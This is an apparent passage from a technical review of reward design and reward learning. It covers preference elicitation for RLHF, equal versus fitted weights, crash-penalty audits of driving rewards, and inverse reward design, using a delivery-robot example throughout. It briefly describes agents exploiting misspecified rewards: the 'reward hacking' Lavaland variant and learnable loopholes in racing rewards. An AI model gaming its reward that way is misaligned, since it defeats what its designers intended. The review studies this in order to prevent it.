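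The ranges can also be very wide. The insulin task has 5,760 steps, so a feature that can lie between 0 and 1 at each step gets a range of 0 to 5,760. A formula can compare outcomes anywhere in that range, but people may judge differences in proportion to the amounts involved, so their answers about extreme outcomes could fail to apply to ordinary ones.

The researchers tested EARS on simulations of pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and self-driving cars on a highway. Each task had two "true" reward functions from earlier work, and the researchers measured the TAC on 500 simulated trajectories. In one test, they used the true reward function to answer 2,000 questions, with some random errors. In another, the language model Gemini 3 answered after reading a description of the objectives. The description was either realistic, like one a careful person might write, or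 very detailed. For comparison, a language model wrote a reward function directly from each description.

| TAC | EARS, answers from the true reward | EARS, realistic description | Written directly, realistic description | EARS, detailed description | Written directly, detailed description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, second reward | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Insulin, first reward | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
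| Insulin, second reward | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Traffic, second reward | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The table leaves out the two reward functions on which EARS did worst. For the first pandemic reward, the TAC was 0.73 with answers from the true reward but only 0.32 with Gemini's answers based on the detailed description. For the first traffic reward, Gemini's answers based on the detailed description gave a TAC of 0.20, about the same as the 0.17 from writing the reward directly. With the realistic description, EARS did worse than direct writing. Comparisons therefore helped most where a language model had the right information but could not turn it into a good formula, as with the first insulin reward.

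The scores in the first column are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers measured the TAC on the same 500 trajectories they had used to fit a substitute for the true reward functions. They needed a substitute because the true functions apply to steps in the simulator and cannot score an imagined list of totals.

EARS also often needed fewer answers than methods that learned from real trajectories, and never needed more. But those methods chose their questions at random and fitted neural networks, so the comparison doesn't show whether imagined outcomes are as informative as real ones. The choice of features certainly mattered. When EARS used the simulator's raw variables instead of the features from the conversation, the TAC fell from 0.74 to 0.44 on one insulin reward and from 0.71 to 0.07 on the other.

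None of these tests used human labelers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that people may be unable to judge outcomes that could never happen. People would also make mistakes. The half-space version of EARS searches for questions that earlier answers leave open, so it has the same difficulty catching mistakes as Shi and Knox's method.

Other researchers have kept hypothetical outcomes closer to real behaviour. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) reports that a method called ReQueST learned to recognize every unsafe state in a navigation task without visiting any. The methods it was compared with recognized none, and their agents failed 75 percent of the time. *CRED* (2026) chooses an environment for each question and generates two trajectories in it. The robot's operator could be shown two trips through a simulated crowd before the robot is sent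 to the new district.

### Training labelers to fit the model

If people's answers don't fit the assumed model, a designer can change the model or try to change the answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) usually means fitting a reward to people's comparisons and then training an agent on it.

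A mismatch can arise when people compare short clips of behaviour. In a driving game used to study it, each move loses 1 point, a coin earns 1 and reaching the goal earns 50. Suppose one clip shows a car making three moves away from the goal and picking up a coin (a total of −2), and another shows three moves straight towards the goal (a total of −3). The usual model assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total, which is the first. But people tend to compare clips by regret, which is how far the driver fell short of the best possible play, so they tend to prefer the second. A designer who used totals to fit weights to that answer would infer a negative weight for coins.

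Comparing whole trips avoids this difficulty if the trips start at the same point and involve no chance. The best possible score is then the same for both, so the trip with the higher total score also has the lower regret.

The researchers first taught everyone the game's points, so they knew the true reward. They then tried to move people towards one model or the other:

| Change | Intended model | Answers closer to the model? | Learned reward |
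|---|---|---|---|
| Showing each clip's total or regret | Total | Yes | Better |
| | Regret | Yes | Better |
| Training in the same game | Total | Yes | Worse |
| | Regret | Yes | Better |
| Training in a different game | Total | Yes | Better |
| | Regret | No | Better |
| Rewording the question | Total | Yes | Better |
| | Regret | Not significantly | Better |

A learned reward is "better" if it produced near-optimal play more often than the reward learned from an untrained group's answers. Showing people the figures worked well in an experiment with about 40 people per group, but it requires already knowing the true reward. The other experiments had only 9 or 10 people per group. The statistical tests compared individual answers, and one person's answers are unlikely to be independent, so the results are less certain than they look.

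Training in the same game used examples and practice to teach people to calculate totals or regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that all the training led to better learned rewards, but their own summary of the results lists training on totals in the same game as worse. They attribute this to the difficulty of identifying a reward from totals. In the new game, training on regret did not bring people's answers closer to the regret model, possibly because it tired them out, or because untrained people already followed regret fairly closely. The learned reward improved anyway, so something other than closer agreement, perhaps chance, must explain the gain.

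Rewording the question takes much less effort. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage attention to totals, the researchers instead asked which path had better immediate outcomes. To encourage attention to regret, they asked which path reflected better decision-making. In a version of the game with random teleportation, a third wording, meant to make people consider both the total and how promising the final position was, instead moved answers significantly towards regret. A designer who rewords a question therefore has to test how the new wording affects answers.

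In these experiments, the researchers could tell whether an intervention had corrected an error, because everyone had learned the same points and better answers led to a reward closer to those points. The robot's designer has no such standard. Suppose the designer trains the operator to give a close pass the same value at every speed. The answers will fit a weighted sum better, and the operator may begin to pass an independence test. But the operator had a good reason for caring more about close passes at 15 km/h, and the answers no longer reflect it.

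Explaining the question is easier to justify. An operator may take "which clip is better?" to mean "which robot is more competent?" when the designer wants a judgement of the events in the clip. Clearer wording can fix this misunderstanding without changing either person's values. Baron's second experiment used another kind of correction. Asking people to compare purchases instead of rating them separately removed a detectable range effect, without telling them how much a minute should be worth.

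Magnitude effects are harder to classify, because a changed answer on a longer trip can reflect either proportional thinking or a real change in the value of time. The designer should record the operator's untrained answers first, then show the conflicting ones side by side and let the operator keep both, as Baron did when he offered consistent answers only as suggestions. If the operator calls one of them a mistake, the designer can correct it and train other labelers to avoid it. If the operator stands by both, the designer has to change the reward function.

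## When errors in the weights change what the agent does

A wrong weight does harm only if it changes which trip the robot takes. In the 1970s several psychologists argued that this seldom happens. They advised putting all the features on a standard scale and weighting them equally instead of asking people for weights. Their mathematics is mostly sound, but it assumes that good levels of one feature tend to come with good levels of the others. An agent that is good at maximizing its reward ends up choosing among options where this assumption no longer holds.

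### The case for equal weights

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) summarizes five comparisons that Dawes and Corrigan published in 1974. In each, people predicted an outcome from several measurements, such as a student's first-year grades from ten test scores and ratings. Dawes and Corrigan compared those predictions with weighted sums of the same measurements, including sums with random weights. They drew 10,000 sets of random weights, fixing only whether each measurement raised or lowered the sum.

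| Correlation with the outcome | People | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to other data | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades (two groups of judges) | 0.33 and 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Value of an ellipse | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

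Equal weights beat the human judges every time, and usually beat weights that a statistician had fitted to other data, because fitted weights pick up the noise in a small sample. The ellipses are the most surprising case, because an equally weighted sum correlated 0.97 with their true values even though no weighted sum was the right form. The experimenters had calculated each value by multiplying the ellipse's size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs and adding the products. Dawes quotes the lesson he and Corrigan drew, which was to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add".

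Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, explained part of this with a theorem. Take uncorrelated features on a standard scale, and suppose each true weight is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. If the designer sets them all to 0.5, the share of variance lost is the sum of the squared errors. An error of 0.1 in one weight costs only 0.01. The average squared error is 1/48 per feature, so with three features the predictions explain about 6 percentage points less of the variance. (Wainer's proof gives 1/96, which leaves out a division by the width of the interval.)

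The loss grows with the square of the error, so halving an error cuts the loss to a quarter, and weights that are roughly right do almost as well as perfect ones. Dawes credits von Winterfeldt and Edwards with naming this a flat maximum. Some modellers saw it as a drawback because it stops them from telling good models from mediocre ones. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) argues that it is useful because a designer can choose whichever model is cheapest to build and use.

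### How correlation between features protects the ranking

Let w be the true weights, ŵ the mistaken ones, and R the table of correlations between the standardized features. The two weighted sums then correlate at

r = (w·Rŵ) / √((w·Rw)(ŵ·Rŵ))

Dawes gives the example of two people who weight features X and Y in opposite ways, one using X + 2Y and the other 2X + Y. If X and Y have a correlation of ρ, the formula reduces to

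r = (4 + 5ρ) / (5 + 4ρ)

| Correlation between X and Y | Correlation between the two sums |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 0.80 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 |
| −0.8 | 0 |
| −0.9 | −0.36 |

When features X and Y rise together, an option that scores well on one usually scores well on the other, so it hardly matters which gets the larger weight. Adding more features does not undo this effect. Newman (1976), in *Differential Weighting in Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement*, calculated that for two to ten uncorrelated features, scores based on equal weights and scores based on weights that follow a ranking share at least about 79 percent of their variance. But if X and Y are strongly negatively correlated, a person who gives X the larger weight and a person who gives Y the larger weight will disagree about nearly everything.

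### Options that are not dominated

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every feature and better on at least one. Any set of positive weights ranks the dominating option higher, so we can reject the other without eliciting weights. The options that no other option dominates form the Pareto frontier, where an option that is better than another on one feature is worse on at least one other feature.

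McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, pointed out that removing dominated options weakens the case for equal weights. With two features, any remaining option that is better on one must be worse on the other, so the correlation between the features is negative even if it was positive in the full list. McClelland simulated a range of plausible frontiers and found correlations between −0.73 and −1. With more features, the average correlation is still negative but weaker, because a gain on one feature can be offset by small losses on several others.

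The table below shows this effect for six of the delivery robot's trips in the crowded district, all using the same amount of energy. The second-to-last column uses the true penalty for a close pass, and the last column uses the penalty that results from keeping the first district's range weights.

| Trip (invented figures) | Minutes | Close passes | Cost at 10 minutes a pass | Cost at 1 minute a pass |
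|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 10 | 8 | 90 | **18** |
| Short detour | 14 | 5 | 64 | 19 |
| Long detour | 20 | 3 | **50** | 23 |
| One wrong turn | 24 | 20 | 224 | 44 |
| Two wrong turns | 27 | 30 | 327 | 57 |
| Lost in the market | 30 | 40 | 430 | 70 |

Across all six trips, minutes and close passes have a correlation of 0.85, and the two cost columns have a correlation of 0.99. The tenfold error still changes the robot's choice, because the first three trips dominate the others, and among those three the cost columns have a correlation of −0.88 and rank the trips in opposite orders. With the true weight, the robot takes the long detour, which is 10 minutes longer than the direct route but has 5 fewer close passes. With the mistaken weight, it takes the direct route and loses value equivalent to 40 minutes on every such trip.

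The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares how a person and a reward function order pairs of outcomes, would not capture much of this. It is 0.6 for all six trips but −1 for the three that a competent robot would consider. Adding more bad trips to the test would raise the overall score without improving the robot's choice.

*Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making* (Stillwell and Edwards, 1979) reports a larger simulation that David Seaver ran in 1973. Seaver generated 1,000 five-feature options, of which only 100 were undominated, and took 81, 49, 25, 9 and 1 as the true weights. Totals computed with equal weights correlated 0.752 with the true totals over all the options, but only 0.514 over the undominated ones, where nine of the ten correlations between features were negative. Weights of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, which are quite wrong but in the right order, gave correlations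 of 0.970 over all the options and 0.959 over the undominated ones.

Newman found the same kind of sensitivity in real data. The Automobile Club of Southern California had scored 24 cars on 11 features, some of which conflicted, such as fuel economy and acceleration. The club's own weights put the Volvo 164E first with 68 points. Equal weights put the BMW 530i first, with 87 points to the Volvo's 86. But under the club's weights, the BMW had only 59 points, 13 percent fewer than the Volvo, and tied for eighth place.

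### How much a wrong choice costs

McClelland proposed an alternative to correlation, because correlation measures agreement over a whole list of options and an agent picks only one. His measure divides the value of the option chosen with the mistaken weights by the value of the best option available, using the true weights to calculate both values.

The correlation between approximate and true totals can overstate or understate the quality of the resulting choice. Stillwell and Edwards give an example with four undominated cars in which the totals from equal weights and true weights have a correlation of 0.90, but choosing by equal weights gives the wrong car and loses 17.3 percent of the value. In McClelland's main example, the frontier is a quarter circle, x² + y² = 1, and the true weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Equal weights account for only about 12 percent of the variance in the true totals,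 but choosing by them keeps about 90 percent of the available value.

The best point on a circle lies in the direction of the weight vector, so the share of value kept is the cosine of the angle between the true and mistaken weights. An error of 10 degrees loses 1.5 percent of the value. In this example, equal weights are off by 27 degrees and lose about 11 percent before rounding, while swapping the two weights loses 40 percent. So the frontier also has a flat maximum, but only for moderate errors.

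Errors in the weights can do more harm on other frontiers. McClelland varied the exponent a in xᵃ + yᵃ = 1. With an exponent of 8, one option is nearly the best on both features, and equal weights never lose more than 8.3 percent. With an exponent of 1.1, the frontier is almost a straight line, and a small change in the weights can move the choice from one end towards the other. Equal weights then lose 11 percent even when the true weights are 0.4 and 0.6, and nearly half in the worst case.

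When there are only a few options, the choice stays the same over a range of weights and then switches to another option. Both sides of the argument used the example of choosing handgun ammunition for the Denver police in the 1970s. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman had experts rate 80 bullets on stopping an attacker and on avoiding serious injury. Policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones, and the city adopted the bullet that scored highest. The new bullet was better than the old one on both counts, so any positive weights would have favoured the change, although Dawes presents it as a success for equal weights.

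Weights did matter for the choice among the best bullets. McClelland found that a weighted sum could select only three of the 80:

| Weight on stopping an attacker | Stopping score | Avoiding-injury score |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.33 to 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| Above 0.54 | 1 | 0 |

Equal weights selected the middle bullet, but a weight of 0.55 would have selected the one most likely to kill. If the true weight had been 0.7, the middle bullet would have provided only 65 percent of the available value.

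McClelland's percentages depend on which outcome counts as zero. If the worst trip in the robot's table counts as zero, the direct route is worth 340 and the long detour 380, so a robot that takes the direct route keeps 89 percent of the available value. If the three bad trips are left out, the direct route becomes the worst option and the robot keeps none of the available value. The operator loses 40 minutes either way. For a reward with per-unit weights, the loss in minutes or money is easier to interpret than the percentage. McClelland accepts that losing even 5 percent may be too much where many people's safety is at stake.

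His procedure for checking a particular problem works just as well with minutes. The designer lists the undominated options, tries each plausible set of true weights against each set the agent might use, and records the loss:

| Price per close pass in the reward | Trip chosen | Loss if the true price is 1 minute | If it is 2 minutes | If it is 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.33 minutes | Direct route | 0 | 2 | 40 |
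| 1.33 to 3 minutes | Short detour | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| Above 3 minutes | Long detour | 5 | 2 | 0 |

If the true weight is 10, the designer can set it anywhere above 3 without changing the trip. Swing weighting is therefore accurate enough here, since it gave about 6.6 minutes in the earlier calculation. Direct importance ratings gave 2.1, which would lose 14 minutes a trip. A designer who can't tell whether the true weight is 1 or 10 risks losing 5 minutes by setting it too high, but 40 by setting it too low.

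### Random and systematic errors

Jia, Fischer and Dyer (1998), in *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error*, simulated people whose judgements were right on average but varied at random. Weights based on stated ratios led to better decisions than weights based on a ranking when the errors were small or moderate, and equally good ones when the errors were large. Both led to substantially better decisions than equal weights in every case. The simulation supports the claim that decisions can tolerate noisy weights, but not the advice to skip elicitation.

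A correct ranking is not enough for the robot, although McClelland also thought it usually was. The rank-order centroid formula gave a weight of 1.1 minutes per close pass for the crowded district, and with that weight the robot would take the direct route and lose the same 40 minutes as before.

Random errors are also easier to reduce. If an operator's answers scatter between 5 and 20 minutes around a true value of 10, the robot takes the long detour with every one of them, and averaging several answers brings the estimate closer to the true value. An operator who fails to adjust for the wider range gives a value near 1 each time, so averaging a hundred answers still gives about 1, and a hundred operators with the same habit would agree with each other. The biases found in elicitation mostly shift answers in a consistent direction like this. Splitting an attribute can even change the ranking,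 since dividing energy use into four parts gave it as much total weight as close passes in the earlier example.

A simple inequality shows when a systematic error becomes expensive. Suppose A is truly the best option, but the agent chooses B because B scores at least as well under the mistaken weights ŵ. Then

loss = w·(φ(A) − φ(B)) ≤ (w − ŵ)·(φ(A) − φ(B))

If only one weight is wrong, the loss is at most the error in that weight times the difference between the two options on that feature. For the robot, this limit is 9 × 5 = 45 minutes, and the actual loss is 40 minutes.

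Keeping old range weights can make both factors larger at once. In the crowded district, the weight on each pass falls to a tenth of its proper value, and two trips can differ by ten times as many passes. Jia and colleagues simulated only unbiased errors, so their results don't cover this case.

### Crash risk in published driving rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, looked for errors in reward functions that researchers had used. They reviewed 19 papers on training autonomous vehicles by reinforcement learning and studied ten of them in detail, usually with help from the papers' authors. Nine of the ten gave enough information to calculate the total reward for an imagined drive.

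Seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher total reward to a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination than to a car that stays parked. The reward for progress over half the trip outweighed the penalty for the collision.

For the other two, Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better policy. If p is the probability of arriving safely, the break-even point is where

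G(parked) = p × G(arrives) + (1 − p) × G(crashes)

and G is the total reward. Each crash then comes with p/(1 − p) completed trips and half of an unfinished one, so the distance driven per crash is

(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip

Suppose a 10 km trip earns 100 points if the car arrives, 50 points minus a collision penalty if it crashes halfway, and nothing if it stays parked. With a penalty of 40, the crash earns 10 points, which is better than staying parked. With a penalty of 150, more than the whole trip is worth, the crash earns −100. Driving is then still worthwhile whenever the chance of a crash is below 0.5, even for a car that crashes every 15 km. To make driving worthwhile only for a car that goes at least a million kilometres between crashes, the designer would need a penalty of about 10 million.

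Few people would write down that number if asked to rate the importance of safety from 1 to 100. The nine published reward functions were also far too lenient. Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 by multiplying that age group's normal rate by 37. None of the reward functions required safer driving than that, and even the strictest would give driving a higher score than not driving for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers.

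One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real safety standards don't apply. The totals also leave out discounting, although nearly all the papers gave later rewards less weight in training. The audit covers reward functions, so it does not show how often the trained cars crashed. A car that earns more by arriving than by crashing has a reason to avoid collisions even when the penalty is small. The low penalty causes problems when the car can save time by taking a risk, because the designer has set the penalty too low relative to the value of the time saved.

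Some designers may keep the crash penalty low on purpose, because an agent penalized too heavily for crashing early in training may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but suggest starting from a better driving policy or raising the penalty in stages until it reaches its true value. A designer who uses temporary penalties to help training still has to work out the final one.

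Knox and colleagues propose eight checks, including the comparison of a crash with staying parked and the break-even calculation. They regard failing any of the first five as a flaw in the reward, and failing any of the last three as a warning.

| Check | What the audit found |
|---|---|
| Rewards for a style of driving instead of its results | 13 of 19 papers, and arguably 2 more |
| Ordering that contradicts what people agree on | 7 of 9 ranked the crash above staying parked |
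| Too much tolerance of risk | All 9 |
| Loopholes that an agent can learn | No blatant ones; a racing car that kept to the centre of the track |
| Missing features | All 10, in the researchers' judgement |
| Features that count the same thing twice | No count; a collision penalty and repair costs would overlap |
| Weights tuned by trial and error | All 8 whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description of the task | 9 of 10 |

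Trial and error probably helps to explain the low penalties. All eight groups of authors started with a linear reward, trained an agent, and adjusted the weights or features until the agent drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues warn that this method fits the reward to one learning algorithm and one amount of training, and suspect that designers then train the final agent for longer.

The frontier may explain why longer training could expose a bad weight. A half-trained car may be slow and still crash often, and almost any positive weights will rank its drives correctly, because the better ones are both faster and safer. The size of the collision penalty starts to matter once the car is skilled enough to trade safety for speed. A designer who tunes the weights on early drives may never see that tradeoff. Imagined drives can reveal it before any training, as the parked car did, if the designer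 compares options a skilled driver might have to choose between, such as overtaking on a blind bend and waiting behind a tractor.

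## Using weights in an environment they were not set for

Even with the wrong weights, the delivery robot may have taken the best trip every day in the first district, because the error didn't affect any choice there. The error could affect its choices in a new district.

### What one environment leaves undetermined

Suppose no trip in the first district crosses a busy road. The robot would make the same trips whether the designer gave road crossings a penalty of 0 minutes, a penalty of 20 minutes, or even a bonus, so the designer could not learn which weight is right by watching it there, even for years.

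A less obvious problem arises when features always move together, because the wrong weights can then give the right scores. Suppose the designer sets the weights on flat ground, where every trip uses 2 cents of energy a minute. With the true weights of 1 per minute and 0.25 per cent, each extra minute adds a penalty of 1.5. Weights of 0.5 per minute and 0.5 per cent add the same penalty, so every trip on flat ground gets the same score. In a hilly district, the robot might have to choose between a steep route (10 minutes, 60 cents) and a gentle one (25 minutes, 30 cents). The true penalties are 25 for the steep route and 32.5 for the gentle one. The other weights make them 35 and 27.5, so the robot takes the gentle route and loses the equivalent of 7.5 minutes.

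Both problems have the same cause. A linear reward affects choices only through the differences between outcomes. If the designer's weights differ from the true ones by e, the error has no effect when

e·(φ(A) − φ(B)) = 0 for every pair of available outcomes A and B

On flat ground, each extra minute adds 2 cents. Since e is −0.5 for minutes and +0.25 for cents, the product is −0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 0. The error remains harmless in a new environment if every difference between outcomes there is a combination of differences from the old one. The steep route takes 15 minutes less than the gentle one but costs 30 cents more, and no combination of flat trips gives that difference.

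This condition assumes that the designer knows the score of every trip, not just which trip the robot chose. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, describe the weights that fit an agent's choices as an intersection of half-spaces, one for each option the agent turned down. In the crowded district, any weight above 3 minutes per close pass makes the robot take the long detour, so the designer cannot tell from its choice whether the weight is 4 or 10. Weights that lie in every half-space from several environments are safe in all of those environments.

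Feedback narrows down the possible rewards more in some environments than in others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two small grids with the same features but different layouts. Every reward that fits optimal behaviour in the first grid also fits in the second, but not the other way round. Even unlimited feedback from the second grid would therefore not rule out some rewards that fail in the first.

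Changing the environment can resolve ambiguities about the reward that more feedback cannot. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), a robot arm had to learn to keep away from a laptop. Every model trained on corrections to the arm's path learned to avoid the place where the laptop and a cup had been standing. When the corrections moved the laptop instead, one of the models learned to avoid the laptop itself.

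### When a learned reward transfers

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's behaviour, and researchers in the field have worked out when the inferred reward holds in other environments. They often assume that the expert picks better actions more often, but not always the best one. How often the expert picks each action then shows how much better it is, which removes the ambiguity between 4 minutes and 10. These frequencies do not help with differences that never came up in the expert's choices.

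Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found an exact test for whether the behavior of experts in two environments determines the reward, apart from an added constant. The test checks the rank of a matrix built from the two environments' dynamics, the rules for how actions lead to new states. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the test is easier to pass with fewer features. Some rewards fail it with any number of experts, because part of the environment, such as the weather, changes regardless of what anyone does. The undetermined part of the reward is harmless as long as the agent can't influence the weather either.

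Passing the test is not enough when the designer has only a limited number of demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) give an example with one good state and one bad state in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The expert's actions have no effect on the next state in one training environment and almost none in the other. The expert therefore acts nearly at random in both, and a reward with the opposite sign, which favours the bad state, fits the behaviour almost perfectly. In a third environment, where the agent can choose to stay in the good state, that reward makes it leave.

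Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of how different two environments are. They prove that two sufficiently different environments are enough for transfer to any dynamics, while one is enough only for small changes in dynamics. For the robot, this means the weight of a feature that varied only slightly in the first district is nearly as uncertain as the weight of one that never varied.

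Other results are more pessimistic. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of models of the expert, a learned reward is not guaranteed to transfer to different dynamics, or to an agent that discounts future rewards slightly differently. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), changing the outcome of one action in one state can make two previously equivalent rewards disagree completely, with one favouring that action as often as possible and the other as rarely as possible. These worst cases probably require rather extreme rewards. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour get a more hopeful result for small changes, partly by keeping the reward within a bounded set. A short list of features with plausible limits on each weight restricts the reward in much the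 same way.

The most recent result, in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), deals directly with weighted sums. It divides the loss in a new environment into two parts. The first part shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second comes from combinations of weights that no training environment tested, and more demonstrations in those environments can't reduce it.

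Villin and colleagues therefore let the learner choose the environment for the expert's next demonstration. It picks the one that would reveal most about the weights that are still uncertain. In one experiment, they collected 100 demonstrations from a varied set of ten environments and measured the worst loss over 1,000 new ones. The loss was 0.24 when all the demonstrations came from one environment, 0.20 when the learner took the ten in turn, and 0.13 when it chose the environments itself. In a set of 100 mazes, the learner did as well with 20 demonstrations when it chose the mazes as it did with 100 when it took them in turn.

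The learner often chose mazes where the expert could reach no goal. An expert who wanders at random in such a maze reveals that all the squares within reach are worth the same. The experts were simulated and followed the assumed model exactly, so the figures show what a good choice of environment can save under ideal conditions. A designer can still use the idea by showing the operator a simulated street with road crossings, even if a real trip there would make no sense.

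### Inverse reward design

Inverse reward design uses the same reasoning on weights that a designer has written down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the designer had a particular training environment M in mind and was more likely to write weights that work well there. If w is the true set of weights, the probability of writing ŵ is

P(ŵ | w, M) ∝ exp(β w·φ(ŵ))

where φ(ŵ) is the average feature totals that result when the robot maximizes ŵ in M. The number β describes how good the designer is at the job. At β = 0 the designer writes weights at random, and with a very large β the designer always writes weights that lead to the best behaviour in M. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible set of true weights:

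P(w | ŵ, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ(ŵ)) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability the robot gives w before it sees the designer's weights. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ(w′)) over every set of weights w′ that the designer could have written. Dividing by Z(w) stops the robot from favouring a w merely because that w gives every trip a high score.

Suppose the robot can take only the quick trip or the careful one, and the designer chooses between two sets of weights, one leading to each trip. The designer writes the set that leads to the careful trip. If avoiding a close pass is really worth 10 minutes, a designer with β = 1 would write this set 98.9 percent of the time, as in the Bradley-Terry model. If it is worth 5 minutes, the careful trip is worse by 5.5, and the designer would write this set 0.4 percent of the time. A robot that starts with even odds on the two values becomes 99.6 percent sure that avoiding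 a close pass is worth 10 minutes.

The robot learns nothing about the penalty for crossing a road. Neither trip crosses one, so the designer's choice is equally likely whether the true penalty is 0 or 20 minutes. Even if the designer wrote 0, the odds between 0 and 20 don't change.

Calculating Z(w) takes a lot of computation, because the robot has to plan a trip for every w′. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate Z(w) with a random sample of weights. Alternatively, the robot can use ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, as if the designer had demonstrated the training behaviour β times.

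### Planning for the worst plausible weights

Maximizing the average reward would waste much of this information, since it amounts to using the average weights. At even odds, the robot would charge 10 minutes for each road crossing and treat the figure as certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of plausible weights and choose the trip ξ with the best worst case:

maximize over ξ the minimum over w of w·φ(ξ)

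The robot then charges 20 minutes for a crossing.

Finding the worst-case weights requires a reference point. Adding a constant to the score of every trip doesn't change how one set of weights ranks the trips, but adding a different constant for each set can change which set is the worst. In tests, the best reference point was the average behaviour in training, which makes the robot fall back on that behaviour when it is uncertain. Choosing the worst weights separately at each step also worked better than choosing one worst set for the whole trip. The researchers suspect this is because a small sample of weights may contain no single set that is pessimistic about every kind of terrain.

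They tested the method in Lavaland, a grid where a robot must reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, with no lava. The test maps were 5 percent lava, 66.5 percent dirt and 28.5 percent grass. They measured how often the robot touched lava.

| Version | What the robot could observe | Why the written reward failed |
|---|---|---|
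| Side effect | The terrain type, including lava | The weight on lava made no difference in training |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors that always agreed in training | Lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per square, with no lava indicator | The designer fitted the reward to examples of the other terrains |
| Classifier | The same numbers, sorted into known terrains | The classifier sometimes took lava for the target |

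A robot that took the written reward literally often drove into the lava. A robot using inverse reward design reliably avoided lava in the first two versions and did about as well with raw observations. The classifier version was much harder for every method, since a single misclassified square can attract the robot.

In these tests, the researchers drew the weights at random in the first two versions and fixed the target values themselves in the others, rather than having people design a reward. The results therefore show that the inference works when its assumptions hold, but not whether designers make this kind of error.

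The method can also make a robot too cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot avoiding unknown lava will also avoid an unknown pot of gold. Likewise, the delivery robot would avoid a harmless road crossing that saved 19 minutes.

Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum could cause more harm, because the method can find the true reward only if it is among the candidates, which are all weighted sums. The effects of close passes and speed multiply, so none of the candidates would be right. Further evidence might then make the robot more confident in a wrong candidate, and it would stop being careful.

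### More environments and better questions

In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) had designers write separate weights for each environment, then inferred one common reward by multiplying the probabilities from all of them. They tested this with 30 people using a grid and 60 people using a robot arm that had to avoid a person and a vase. Designing separate rewards took 51.4 percent less time on average than tuning one reward for all the environments together, and led to 69.8 percent less lost reward in new environments.

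The advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five features. The task was easy either way with two features and equally hard either way with all five. Participants copied a path on the screen instead of expressing their own preferences, so the study measures how well people can tune weights once they know what they want.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the designer's errors in different environments are independent. If the designer underweights close passes in every crowded street, combining the weights from ten streets will make the robot more confident in the wrong weight.

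Asking about second-best options can reveal more than asking for the best one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who adjusts a flight-shopping assistant until it picks the right flight, a $7 nonstop. She doesn't notice that she has put no penalty on overnight flights, because the assistant hasn't yet chosen one by mistake. The method then offers her two reward functions, one that would pick a $6 overnight flight and one that would pick an $8 daytime flight. Her choice reveals a preference about overnight flights that the $7 flight could not, much as her answer to a decision analyst's trade-off question would.

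In simulations, asking about small random sets of reward functions led to better choices in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design, after as few as five questions. Mindermann and colleagues also confirmed that when the true reward included interactions but the method assumed a weighted sum, it became confident but chose badly. Questions about linear rewards still worked as long as the set of possible true rewards included the interactions. However, the method cannot learn the weight of a feature that is missing from its training environment.

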